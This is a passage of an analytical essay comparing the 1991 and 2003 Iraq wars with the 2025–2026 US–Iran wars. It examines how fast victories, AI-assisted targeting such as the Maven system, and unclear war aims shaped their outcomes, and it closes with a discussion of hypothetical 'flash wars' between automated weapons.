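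Bush had also hoped for more than he announced. In a 1994 letter that Jamieson quotes, he recalled a strong feeling that Iraq's defeated army would get rid of Saddam. Saddam thought he had won. According to a study of his captured recordings, he believed that he had retreated skilfully and that the Americans had lacked the nerve to threaten his regime. He saw the fight against the Shia and the Kurds as the real war.

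Speed is a poor explanation for this unfinished ending. Schaill blames the plan's lack of a defined end state, although he adds that the suddenness of victory made the gap more obvious. Officials had six months between the invasion of Kuwait and the ground attack to decide on terms. In early February, three weeks before his troops moved, an American corps commander asked how the war would end. A slower offensive would probably have destroyed more of the Republican Guard, but Washington would still have had no policy on the uprisings.

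### The plan of 2003

President George W. Bush, the elder Bush's son, went to war in 2003 to overthrow Saddam and to eliminate his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Investigators later found no stockpiles of such weapons. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, had been planning the invasion since November 2001.

The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, wanted a smaller and faster force than the one that had fought in 1991. Pentagon officials told The Washington Times (2003) that speed and stealth would end the fighting with few casualties. They had some reason to think so, because every tactical aircraft now carried precision weapons, compared with 15 per cent in 1991, so fewer aircraft could destroy more targets. Commanders could also follow enemy movements by drone. However, the final plan was not the smallest one proposed. In December 2002 the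 ground commander, Lieutenant General David McKiernan, argued for a larger invading force and Rumsfeld essentially agreed, according to a timeline from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

The U.S. Army later spent four years on its own history of the war, using nearly 30,000 pages of declassified documents and interviews with Bush and every theatre commander. In *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War*, Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues explain that planners kept the force small because they believed new technology had put American forces a generation ahead of Iraq's and assumed that many Iraqis would welcome them. The first belief proved correct, but the second mattered more after the battle, because planners who expected a welcome did not send enough troops to police hostile cities.

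### Baghdad in three weeks

The invasion began on 20 March 2003. General Tommy Franks, head of Central Command, brought the ground attack forward to secure the southern oilfields. Bush praised him for having the authority and flexibility to do so, in an interview published by The American Presidency Project. Franks sent his main forces straight for the capital and bypassed most of the cities on the way, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special*. By 5 April, his air commander said that the Iraqi army no longer really existed as an organised defence in large formations.

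On 5 April 2003 an American armoured battalion drove up a highway into south-western Baghdad and fought its way through to the airport, in what the soldiers called a thunder run. Two days later Colonel David Perkins led a whole brigade into the government district. His orders allowed for another raid, but he asked to stay overnight because he thought that if his force left, it would have to fight its way back in and Iraqi officials would call the withdrawal a victory. His superiors agreed once other units had secured the road behind him and brought up fuel and ammunition. On 9 April Iraqis and American marines pulled down a statue of Saddam in the centre of the city.

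Military commentators had feared weeks of street fighting. Brookings' *Was the Strategy Brilliant*, a 2003 assessment, credits the planners with cleverness in Baghdad and Basra, where they avoided both a long wait and an immediate all-out assault. Hosmer (2007), in *Why the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion Was So Weak*, notes that the coalition brought down the regime in less than three weeks with relatively few casualties of its own. The thunder runs into Baghdad were a tactical gamble that succeeded. Because of them, a brigade commander's request to spend the night in the city helped determine when Iraq was left without a government.

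The people who were supposed to replace that government were still in Kuwait. Bush had set up the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance, under the retired general Jay Garner, on 20 January, only two months before the invasion. Franks delivered his final war plan four days later, when the postwar arrangements were still unsettled. Weapons and Warfare describes Central Command as formally responsible for security in Iraq but behaving as if someone else would provide it. Gregory Hooker, in a Washington Institute study of the command's planning, also judges the US government's postwar preparation ineffective. Garner reached Baghdad on 21 April, twelve days after the statue fell.

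### An army that went home

India's war in 1971 ended with a signed surrender, but in April 2003 nobody surrendered on behalf of the Iraqi army. American leaflets had urged soldiers to abandon their posts, and most did, often with their weapons. Saddam and his senior officials went into hiding. This collapse was better for everyone than fighting to the end, but it left the Americans with no Iraqi authority that could order the soldiers to keep the peace, and no list of where the soldiers were.

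Looters stripped ministries, hospitals, power stations and arms depots. American soldiers in Baghdad mostly had no orders to stop them and were too few to guard more than a handful of buildings. Garner had expected to find working ministries and appoint a new head for each, but his staff could not run the country through ministries that looters had gutted.

In May Bush replaced him with Paul Bremer, a former diplomat, who headed the new Coalition Provisional Authority. Bremer arrived on 12 May. Four days later he issued Order 1, which barred the top four ranks of Saddam's Baath Party from public employment. It also removed ordinary members from senior posts in ministries, hospitals and universities. A week after that, Order 2 dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. Rayburn and colleagues write that the orders made the situation far worse.

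By the summer, Sunni resistance groups, jihadists, Shia militias and Iranian agents had moved into the gap. The Americans responded by cutting their forces further and trying to hand civil authority to the UN or NATO, until bombings made both impossible. In April 2004 uprisings broke out across the country. The coalition then cleared insurgents from several cities so that Iraqis could vote in 2005. But most Sunnis boycotted the first election, and Shia parties took control of the government and its police.

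The Army historians are most critical of the period that followed. Commanders believed they faced a resistance to foreign troops, so they closed bases and handed responsibility to Iraqi forces. But Sunnis and Shia were mainly fighting each other for power, and many Sunnis saw the new police as part of the enemy. American leaders recognised this only after the bombing of a Shia shrine at Samarra in February 2006, almost three years after the army had taken Baghdad in a three-week campaign. Even then the generals kept to their plan, but Bush lost faith in it and began looking for another.

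### "Catastrophic success"

In late August 2004, Dawn's *Bush admits he misjudged Iraq situation* (2004) reported that Bush had told The New York Times in an interview that he had miscalculated postwar conditions. He called the miscalculation a by-product of a "swift victory", because Saddam's forces had hidden in the cities and rebelled sooner than expected.

Bush named the idea in Time's *George Bush*, an interview from the same election season. He said that if he had to do it again, he would look at the consequences of "catastrophic success", which he defined as "being so successful so fast" that an enemy who should have surrendered or died escaped to fight another day. He admitted a problem but described it as a result of success, and he still insisted that removing Saddam had been right.

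War planners are often said to have used the phrase before the invasion. Rumsfeld made it the title of Chapter 34 of his memoirs, where he cites a list of potential problems that he wrote on 15 October 2002. The list proves that he had thought about what might go wrong, including fighting between Iraq's communities. The chapter title is weaker evidence that planners used the phrase before the invasion, because he chose it years after Bush had made the words famous. Whoever used the phrase first, planners can hardly have been surprised that a fast win was possible, because they had designed the campaign to produce one.

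### Would a slower war have gone better?

Bush was partly right about the enemy. After 1991 Saddam had prepared for another uprising by raising militias and storing weapons around the country. Some of the militiamen fought in the southern cities that the Americans bypassed, and some later joined the insurgency. But a slower army would have had the same trouble finding fighters who wore no uniform. The theory also does not explain the Shia militias or the foreign jihadists, who were not beaten Baathists and many of whom took up arms only after Saddam had gone.

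Another version of the argument is that speed left no time to prepare a government. Had Baghdad held out until July, Garner would have had more staff, and an American division that was still at sea in March would have arrived. But Central Command had spent 16 months planning the invasion, while Bush gave Garner's office two months to prepare for what followed. Britain's planning for Iraq after Saddam was also wholly inadequate, according to Sir John Chilcot's official inquiry, which reported in 2016. The inquiry rejected Tony Blair's argument that he could have foreseen the difficulties only with hindsight. Officials had identified the main risks before the war, including internal fighting and Iranian interference.

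The shortage of troops explains more. A rule of thumb from earlier occupations is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 500,000 for Iraq's 25 million people. The invasion force had fewer than 200,000 ground troops. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, had told the Senate in February 2003 that the occupation would need several hundred thousand. A large force can also move quickly, though Rumsfeld's supporters might argue otherwise. In 1991, more than half a million American troops were in the region, and the ground offensive took four days. A government can also win quickly with a small army and send a larger one after it.

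Speed did make the troop shortage worse in one way, because Baghdad fell so easily that American leaders thought they could leave soon. In April 2003 they cancelled the deployment of another division, and Franks told his commanders to prepare to cut the force to about 30,000 by September. The landing at Inchon had made officials similarly confident in 1950. More troops alone would not have been enough, though, because soldiers had no orders to stop the looting.

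Bremer's two orders failed for a different reason, which was that the political decisions came too fast. He issued both within eleven days of arriving. In March Bush had approved a plan to keep most of the regular army and put it to work on reconstruction, and American officers were already talking to Iraqi officers about calling their men back. Powell, by then secretary of state, later said that nobody had consulted him about the change. As Bremer's defenders point out, the army had already disbanded itself, looters had wrecked its barracks, and Shia and Kurdish leaders would have resisted its return. But an offer of pay could have brought many of the men back, and with Order 2 Bremer instead told several hundred thousand trained men that they had no future in the new state. He promised them monthly payments only after weeks of protests. Order 1 did similar damage among teachers, engineers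 and administrators, many of whom had joined the party to keep their jobs.

The looting came weeks before these decisions, so they cannot explain it. According to the Army historians, the struggle for power among Iraqis began with the fall of Saddam. Having too few troops and no plan to govern created the power vacuum, and the orders then gave more recruits to the most dangerous groups that had moved into it.

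Perhaps no campaign could have achieved both of Bush's aims, ending Saddam's rule and creating a stable, friendly democracy. The political scientist Alexander Downes's research on regime change supports some pessimism. Half a million soldiers might have kept the peace in Baghdad, but Sunnis, Shia and Kurds would still have had to agree on how to share power after decades of dictatorship. However, the Kurdish north stayed fairly calm, and Iraqis have voted regularly since 2005, so the worst years were probably not inevitable. In 1991 the elder Bush's advisers left Saddam in place partly to avoid a long occupation, which the younger Bush's government took on in 2003 with a much smaller army.

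## The war with Iran in 2025 and 2026

American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day of the war in 2026, but the Iranian state did not collapse as the Iraqi state had in 2003 when American troops reached Baghdad. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and about 13,000 in less than six weeks, helped by software that sorted intelligence and suggested what to strike. In early December 2026, nine months after the first strikes, the two governments still had no settlement. The Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf, had been open when the war began but was now unsafe for ships.

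### The Twelve-Day War

Israel and the United States had already fought Iran once, in June 2025. On 13 June Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and missile forces, and killed many of its senior commanders and nuclear scientists. American bombers and a submarine struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar the next day, after giving notice, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June.

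President Donald Trump said the American strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the war a historic victory that would stand for generations. Both had some grounds for satisfaction, since the fighting had lasted less than two weeks, the United States had lost nobody in combat, and Iran had not closed the Strait of Hormuz.

But nobody had settled what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium. Before the war Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Within days, reports described a stockpile in an underground facility that the bombs had not damaged. Iran kept International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors out of the bombed sites, and in February 2026 it told the agency that normal inspections were untenable under the threat of attack. The agency had no evidence that Iran was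 building a weapon, but it could no longer confirm how much uranium Iran had or whether it was enriching more.

That same month Trump told Congress that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme. If he was right, the victory of 2025 had stopped the programme for no more than eight months. Like the 1871 treaty between Germany and France, the ceasefire had ended the fighting without resolving the dispute. Iran's restrained response to the first war may also have made a second look less dangerous than it was.

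### The return to war

In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of anti-government protesters. The United States assembled its largest force in the Middle East since 2003 while negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme. Netanyahu pressed Trump for a joint attack aimed at Iran's leaders. Trump ordered the attack on 27 February, with the negotiations unfinished, and the first strikes came at about 9:45 the next morning, Iranian time. They killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, and several other senior officials.

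The Americans called the campaign Operation Epic Fury. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it resulted from "months and in some cases years" of planning against its targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*.

The purpose of the war was less settled. Trump said on the first day that he wanted regime change, and he urged Iranians to overthrow their government. He also spoke of stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, while Israel's defence minister called the attack pre-emptive. Central Command had a narrower task, which its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), covering the first 13 days, describes as dismantling the regime's "security apparatus". An air force can do much of that without bringing down a government.

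### What the software did and what people decided

The Maven Smart System is a software platform built by the American company Palantir. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, says it is meant to combine data from nine major kinds of sensor, including video, intercepted signals and radar, with historical databases. The Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Such software saves the most time in the early steps. It can match a radar return with a drone video and an old intelligence file, then present the result to an officer as a proposed target.

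Maven also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Angelo (2026), in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, reported that the military used Claude in the attack even though Trump had told federal agencies and contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. A language model can summarise reports, answer an analyst's questions in plain English and compare a proposed target with existing records. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, spoke of "a variety of advanced AI tools" that sifted data in seconds, as quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*. Because he was describing the tools as a group, his statement is little help in judging what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

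Cooper has said that people make the final decision to fire, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Drones and the War in Iran*. People also chose the kinds of targets to pursue, set the rules for approving them, and decided when to start and stop. Maven was not used to decide what Iran would have to do for the bombing to end.

It is harder to establish how much the final approval meant. Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, thinks that people who give such approval tend to defer to the system, and sees the same habit in Israel's use of AI in Gaza. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that the software sped up the chain from detection to strike, but argues that analysts must know when to question its recommendations. Speed can make this questioning harder. In RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), the think tank's AI specialist Noah Sylvia said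 that the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to produce targets quickly.

### Counting the strikes

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). Central Command then published running totals, some of which the Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported. Set beside the diplomacy, they look like this:

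| Date in 2026 | Targets struck by US forces | Political events |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February – 1 March | More than 1,000 | Trump calls for regime change |
| 12 March | About 6,000 | Trump has demanded unconditional surrender (6 March) and called the war nearly complete (9 March) |
| 24 March | More than 9,000 | Trump says the war is won; a 15-point American proposal reaches Iran the next day |
| 28 March | More than 11,000 | Iran has rejected the proposal and issued five points of its own |
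| 2 April | More than 12,300 | China and Pakistan have proposed a ceasefire |
| 6 April | More than 13,000 | Iran has turned down a temporary truce and wants a permanent end to the war |
| 8 April | Caine gives the final total as more than 13,000 | A two-week ceasefire begins |

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a widely read Newsweek analysis, puts the figure of 13,000 at the one-month mark, which is about a week too early. On 28 March, one month into the war, CENTCOM gave a total of just over 11,000. Rudaw reported 12,300 for 2 April, and CENTCOM's total reached 13,000 in its sheet of 6 April. These totals exclude Israel's strikes, including those on about 500 targets in its opening attack.

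Arquilla puts the average in the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day, which in theory, he says, leaves just under three minutes to consider each one. That figure assumes that one team dealt with every target in turn. In practice many teams worked at once, and they had chosen a large share of the targets long before the war. Caine's closing figures, reported in Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026), include 4,000 "dynamic" targets, which forces found and attacked in real time. That leaves about 9,000 that planners could have examined in advance. The three-minute figure is therefore a better measure of the system's overall workload than of the time anyone spent on a given target.

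### The school at Minab

On the first day, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The school stood next to a base of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime. According to Arquilla, the targeting data predated the school, which had opened about ten years earlier, and nobody checked it against recent satellite images. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, although American officials had confirmed US involvement to several news organisations.

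Haste only partly explains the deaths at the Minab school, though people often blame it. The opening strikes followed months of planning, and the school had been there for a decade, so there was time to find the mistake. The number of targets probably contributed as much as haste did, because old errors stay on a long list unless someone rechecks every entry. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that an AI system that merely copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error.

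### Terms in the fourth week

On 6 March Trump demanded unconditional surrender, which gave Iran nothing to negotiate over. On 23 March he said his officials were talking to a "top person" in Iran, which an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards denied. Two days later Pakistan delivered the American proposal, which offered relief from sanctions if Iran ended its nuclear programme, limited its missiles, stopped supporting armed groups, and reopened the Strait of Hormuz. Iran wanted an end to attacks on itself and its allies, guarantees against another war, reparations, and recognition of its sovereignty over the strait.

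The detailed American terms reached Iran almost four weeks into the war, after the United States had struck more than 9,000 targets. Sending terms earlier might not have ended the war, because the two countries' terms were so far apart. But the heaviest bombing took place while Trump was publicly asking for surrender.

In early April Pakistan proposed a 45-day truce in two phases. Iran replied with ten points, including a permanent end to the war. On 7 April Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight", and later that day he accepted a two-week ceasefire and called the ten points a workable basis for talks.

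As at Safwan in 1991, the leaders had chosen when to stop fighting more carefully than they had chosen the terms. The parties disagreed about what they had accepted. Pakistan's prime minister said the ceasefire covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting the Iran-backed militia Hezbollah, but Netanyahu and Trump said it did not. Within hours, Israel launched its heaviest strikes of the war on Lebanon, and Iran again stopped ships from passing through the strait.

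Vice President JD Vance met an Iranian delegation in Islamabad on 11 April and left the next day without an agreement. The United States then began a naval blockade of Iran. On 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely but kept the blockade in place.

### Who could speak for Iran

When Prussia captured Napoleon III at Sedan, France lost the man who could have made peace. The killing of Khamenei created a similar but smaller problem, because Iran's constitution provides for a successor. The clerics who make that choice picked his son, Mojtaba, who had been wounded. Ali Larijani, a senior security official who had ruled out talks in the first days, also died during the war. Trump called the Iranian government "seriously fractured, not unexpectedly so", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, emerged as the chief negotiator.

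Iran therefore had negotiators to send to Islamabad within six weeks of losing its leader, and its president signed an agreement with Trump in June. Disagreement over terms, like that between Bismarck and Favre in 1870, explains more of the delay than any lack of someone to negotiate with.

The killings probably did damage in less direct ways. Mojtaba Khamenei had little room to make concessions to the governments that had killed his father. Outsiders also found it hard to tell whose orders the Revolutionary Guards would obey. Iran had prepared for such an attack by letting local units fight on without instructions from the capital, which helped it keep firing but may have made it harder for its leaders to halt the fighting. Both wars had started while Iran was negotiating with the United States, so its new leaders had reason to doubt that another agreement would protect them.

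### The Strait of Hormuz

Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, which is little more than 20 miles wide at its narrowest point. Iran attacked several tankers in the first days and threatened to burn any ship that tried to pass. By 2 March traffic had almost stopped, with about 150 ships waiting.

Iran can close the strait without controlling the water, because shipowners and insurers only have to believe that a voyage is too dangerous. A few drones, mines or missiles launched from the shore are enough to persuade them. By 6 April the United States had damaged or destroyed more than 155 Iranian vessels, but the strait was still closed. According to one report, Iran had lost track of some of its own mines. If so, it could not have reopened the strait immediately even if it had wanted to.

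The closure moved the war onto a slower timescale. An air campaign can destroy a missile depot in an afternoon, but an oil shortage takes months to work through stocks, fuel prices and household budgets. The American blockade also worked slowly. RTÉ reported that Ghalibaf accused the United States of using it to create "economic pressure and internal division". Each government was now waiting for the other's economy or politics to give way, and faster targeting could do little to shorten the wait.

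In late April Iran offered to reopen the strait if the United States lifted its blockade and ended the war, leaving the nuclear programme for later, according to the Associated Press' *Iran offers to reopen Strait of Hormuz if U.S. lifts its blockade* (2026). Seven weeks later the two governments agreed to similar terms. The memorandum that Trump and Iran's president signed on 17 June would open the strait, end the blockade and give negotiators 60 days to deal with the rest. Ahmed, Frankel and colleagues (2026), in *A tentative deal is reached to end the Iran war*, point out that the nuclear questions had taken years to resolve before the 2015 agreement, which Trump abandoned in his first term.

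### Collapse in July

The June memorandum lasted three weeks. It had reopened the Strait of Hormuz but did not specify who would run it. Negotiators met in Doha at the start of July and discussed matters they had supposedly already settled, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Iran wanted other countries to recognise its control of the strait and planned to charge tolls once a toll-free period ended in mid-August.

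Iran then attacked commercial ships, and on 8 July Trump declared the ceasefire "over". Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026) quotes an American official who thought the new round of fighting might last "a day or two, a week or a month". American forces struck along Iran's southern coast and Iran fired at American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain, but the two governments agreed to keep talking. Holland and Alashray's *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (2026) notes that the fighting had pushed up oil prices, which was awkward for Trump before November's congressional elections.

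After about two weeks, Cooper advised the Pentagon and the White House to stop the bombing. He said the strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships and that his forces had hit most of the designated targets. He saw no point in continuing unless Trump wanted to return to a full-scale campaign. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) attributes this account to two people who knew his position. Trump ordered a pause on 24 July.

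The Americans had run out of targets that served the immediate purpose of making the strait safe. Cooper was talking about the July campaign around the strait, but later accounts, including O'Connor's, make it sound as though there was nothing left to bomb in Iran. Cooper also said that 20 per cent of the targets designated for Epic Fury remained, which implies between about 2,000 and 3,000 sites, depending on whether the original list included the 4,000 dynamic targets.

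Concern about a shortage of air-defence interceptors also influenced the pause. Caine had warned privately that a shortage could leave American forces and allies exposed. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) adds that Omani officials were travelling to Tehran to negotiate over the strait, and two regional officials said the pause was meant to protect those talks.

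The July strikes had only a temporary effect. Axios' *Trump weighing limited strikes against Iran to curb Hormuz attacks* (2026) reports that by late August Central Command had drawn up another plan, this time to stop Iran from rebuilding the radars and missiles it used against ships.

### From August to December

The 60 days allowed by the memorandum ran out in mid-August without a settlement. According to The National's *US says Iran refusing concessions in back channel talks* (2026), Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and negotiator, said the dialogue had been good but Trump did not want to "rush to a deal". An Iranian official threatened an attack to break the American blockade, which was again in force.

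By then the United States was demanding much less than in February, when it had wanted a new regime in Tehran. It seemed ready to let Iran and Oman manage the Strait of Hormuz, in the hope that Iran would eventually give way on its nuclear programme, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026). After six months of war there was still no way out in sight, although Trump had repeatedly said that the war was won or a deal nearly complete, according to the Associated Press' *After six months of war in Iran* (2026).

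The American electoral calendar increasingly set the pace. In early September, *Trump aides, fearing a midterm rout, push to keep Iran war 'quiet'* (Bose, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026) reported that Trump's senior aides wanted to avoid any escalation before the November vote. Later that month, negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift the blockade, according to people close to the talks cited in *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (The Straits Times, 2026). Within days Trump had turned down an Iranian offer on the strait, but he left the negotiating channel open (Edwards, 2026, *Why Trump rejected Iran's Hormuz deal but kept the negotiating channel open*).

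The Republicans lost control of Congress on 3 November. O'Connor writes that even Trump and Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed. AFP's *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* described indirect talks on reopening the strait, also on 3 November, but the violence increased again during the month. Iran claimed its first strike on an American base in Kuwait in nearly three months. An Iranian drone killed two Italians there, American forces disabled a merchant ship in the Gulf of Oman, and the Revolutionary Guards said on 28 November that two more tankers had hit mines. Iran's allies in Yemen, the Houthis, had meanwhile begun an offensive and were attacking Saudi airports.

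At the start of December, the United States was trying to isolate Iran economically, Iran was still obstructing the strait, and the two countries had signed nothing to replace the June memorandum. By then the Pentagon estimated that it had spent $48.3 billion on the war.

### Speed and scale mistaken for victory

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised when the war did not bear out the theory. In his view, the military uses targeting software mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The software does not show whether hitting more of them faster leads to strategic success.

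This fits the public record reasonably well. Central Command's fact sheets lead with the number of targets struck, and Trump declared the war won on the day the total passed 9,000. But it is hard to prove that officials believed the numbers amounted to victory, since they had political reasons to announce success whatever they thought. The July episode is a partial exception, because the commander himself said that more strikes of the same kind would achieve nothing. Feldstein's earlier article, *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (2026), discusses the scale of AI-enabled targeting alongside Iran's use of cheaper, indirect methods. Those methods matter here because even strikes on a very good target list could not have stopped much of what Iran did at Hormuz.

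Arquilla blames the US Air Force's "obsession" with high tempo. He describes an ambition, called Dragon, to strike 1,000 targets an hour, which would allow less than four seconds for each decision. He also sees the war as another failure of strategic air power, the attempt to defeat a country from the air without occupying it.

These are two separate criticisms, and the evidence for them differs. A long history supports the argument about air power, and Iran fits the pattern because bombing could not make its government sign an agreement. The argument about tempo is more persuasive on civilian deaths than on the war's outcome. Arquilla notes that strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and 10 hospitals in the following weeks. Slower approval might have prevented some of these strikes, but it's less obvious how it would have produced a settlement.

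Strictly speaking, Arquilla and the Air Force are also describing raw speed, whereas Cooper claimed an advantage in tempo when he said that American leaders could decide "faster than the enemy can react". That was probably true of missile crews and air defences. At Hormuz, however, Iran only had to remain dangerous, so it had little need to react quickly.

### The case for success

Caine made the strongest version of this case on 8 April, when he said that American and allied forces had destroyed Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. He said they had also destroyed about 80 per cent of its air-defence system and hit 450 storage sites for ballistic missiles and 800 for attack drones. If the aim was to dismantle the regime's security apparatus, as Central Command wrote in its fact sheets, the campaign achieved much of it in under six weeks.

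Its defenders can add that a weaker Iran is valuable even without a treaty. A country that has lost most of its air defences must live with the possibility of further attack, and the blockade may yet produce concessions that the bombing did not. They can also point out that fast strikes on launchers destroyed weapons that Iran would otherwise have fired at Israel, the Gulf states and American bases.

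Some of Caine's claim did not last. Iran was again hitting bases in Kuwait and Bahrain in July and struck Kuwait in November, so it could still project power some distance. It recovered its ability to threaten ships within weeks of the July campaign. The wider aims that Trump announced at the outset remain unmet. Khamenei's son leads the same regime, and the uranium was still under negotiation in June. Reopening the strait became an American war aim only because the war had closed it. The war is not over, so any verdict in December 2026 is provisional, but judged by the aims stated in February, the campaign has so far failed. Just Security reached much the same judgment.

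### Would slower targeting have changed the outcome?

Slower targeting could have meant a second check on each fixed site. A school or a barracks does not move, so rechecking about 9,000 planned targets would have meant more work but little other disadvantage for the attackers. The 4,000 dynamic targets required speed because a mobile launcher may be gone within minutes. The Americans could have kept most of the military value of speed while taking far longer to check buildings, and that might well have saved the children at Minab.

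A more gradual campaign probably would not have kept the strait open. Iran had stopped the traffic by the third day in response to the attack itself, and a slower campaign would have left Iran with more missiles to use against ships.

It is also unlikely that diplomats simply needed more time. A ceasefire held, with interruptions, from 8 April to 8 July, giving negotiators three months in which bombing did not set the pace of talks. They produced a memorandum that postponed the nuclear questions and left control of the strait in dispute. If speed had been the main obstacle, they should have made more progress in those months.

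Quillette (2026) argues that the campaign was a failure from the start because its divided architects had muddled their war aims and their theory of victory. The contrast with June 2025 partly supports this. In that war the United States attacked three nuclear sites and stopped, and Iran answered with a limited strike and left the strait open. In 2026 Trump announced that he wanted the regime gone, which gave its leaders a strong reason to close the strait, their most damaging weapon. A smaller attack with a limited purpose might not have led Iran to do so, but it would not have solved the uranium problem.

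Yet clear aims might not have been enough once the strait was closed. The July campaign comes closest to testing this. Its military purpose was narrow, its targets lay in one stretch of coast, and American forces hit most of them in two weeks, but shipping did not return to normal. Iran's long shoreline beside a narrow channel gives it a means of pressure that it can rebuild cheaply. Removing that means of pressure for good would probably take an agreement or troops on the coast.

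That leaves a smaller role for speed, mostly before the war. The ability to kill Iran's leaders and strike 1,000 targets in a day may have persuaded Trump that regime change from the air was feasible, as the landing at Inchon encouraged American officials to think they could unite Korea. The records that would confirm this are not public. The American military had spent months preparing its targets, and years on some of them, and Iran received a detailed list of American conditions on the 26th day of the war.

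## Simulated crises with automated forces and AI decision-makers

No two armies have yet fought a war entirely at machine speed, with each side acting and reacting too fast for people to review each step. People approved the American strikes on Iran in 2026, even when software had proposed the targets. The evidence on machine-speed war therefore comes from games and simulations, which can show how a crisis might go wrong but are much weaker evidence of how often it would.

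### How a flash war would unfold

A flash war is a hypothetical conflict that interacting automated systems start or escalate before leaders can intervene. Suppose the navies of two countries, North and South, are patrolling the same strait during a dispute, and both governments have allowed their software to return fire.

| Time | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A northern drone turns towards a southern warship, and the ship's automatic defences shoot it down | Observed: such defences exist and have hit the wrong aircraft |
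| 5 seconds | Northern software classifies the loss as the start of an attack and fires a missile at the ship's radar | Conjecture |
| 2 minutes | The missile hits. Southern software treats the loss of the radar as preparation for a larger strike and fires at every northern ship in range | Conjecture |
| 10 minutes | Both heads of government hear that their sailors are dying | Partly observed: leaders have often heard late about what their own forces were doing, but not about a battle between machines |
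| Afterwards | Each government has to decide whether to stop, without knowing who started it | Conjecture |

The opening step needs no new technology. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes American warships with an automatic mode that shoots down incoming warheads according to preset rules, and armoured vehicles that intercept a rocket-propelled grenade before the crew knows about it. Such defences also make mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an enemy missile and killed both crew members, but British forces did not fire back because the two countries were allies.

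Automated systems have set one another off in financial markets. In the flash crash of May 2010, trading algorithms helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. A five-second halt in one futures market helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices. Two governments in a crisis have no authority above them that can impose a halt, and they cannot undo the sinking of a ship.

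The conjecture begins with the northern missile, because it requires a government to let software widen a fight as well as defend a ship. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), defence researcher Burgess Laird explains why this might be dangerous. A state that fears losing quickly to autonomous weapons has a reason to strike first. Once fighting starts, leaders have less time to exchange messages or look for a way out. If one side holds back to make room for talks, a person might recognise the gesture, but Laird worries that software programmed to exploit every tactical opening could attack instead.

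A faster pace would allow more misreadings before leaders could intervene. If leaders need a time *T* to understand events and give an order, and the two systems exchange moves every *t*, then *n* = *T*/*t* exchanges take place first. If each exchange carries a chance *q* of a serious misreading, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an invented *q* of 1 per cent and leaders who need ten minutes, that chance is 2 per cent if the systems exchange moves every five minutes and 70 per cent if they do so every five seconds.

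The calculation unrealistically treats every exchange as independent. It also ignores physical limits, such as the minutes missiles take to arrive and the number a ship can carry. Cyber warfare has fewer such limits. According to an article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, people will be excluded from decisions in cyber and electronic warfare because waiting for them would cause critical delays.

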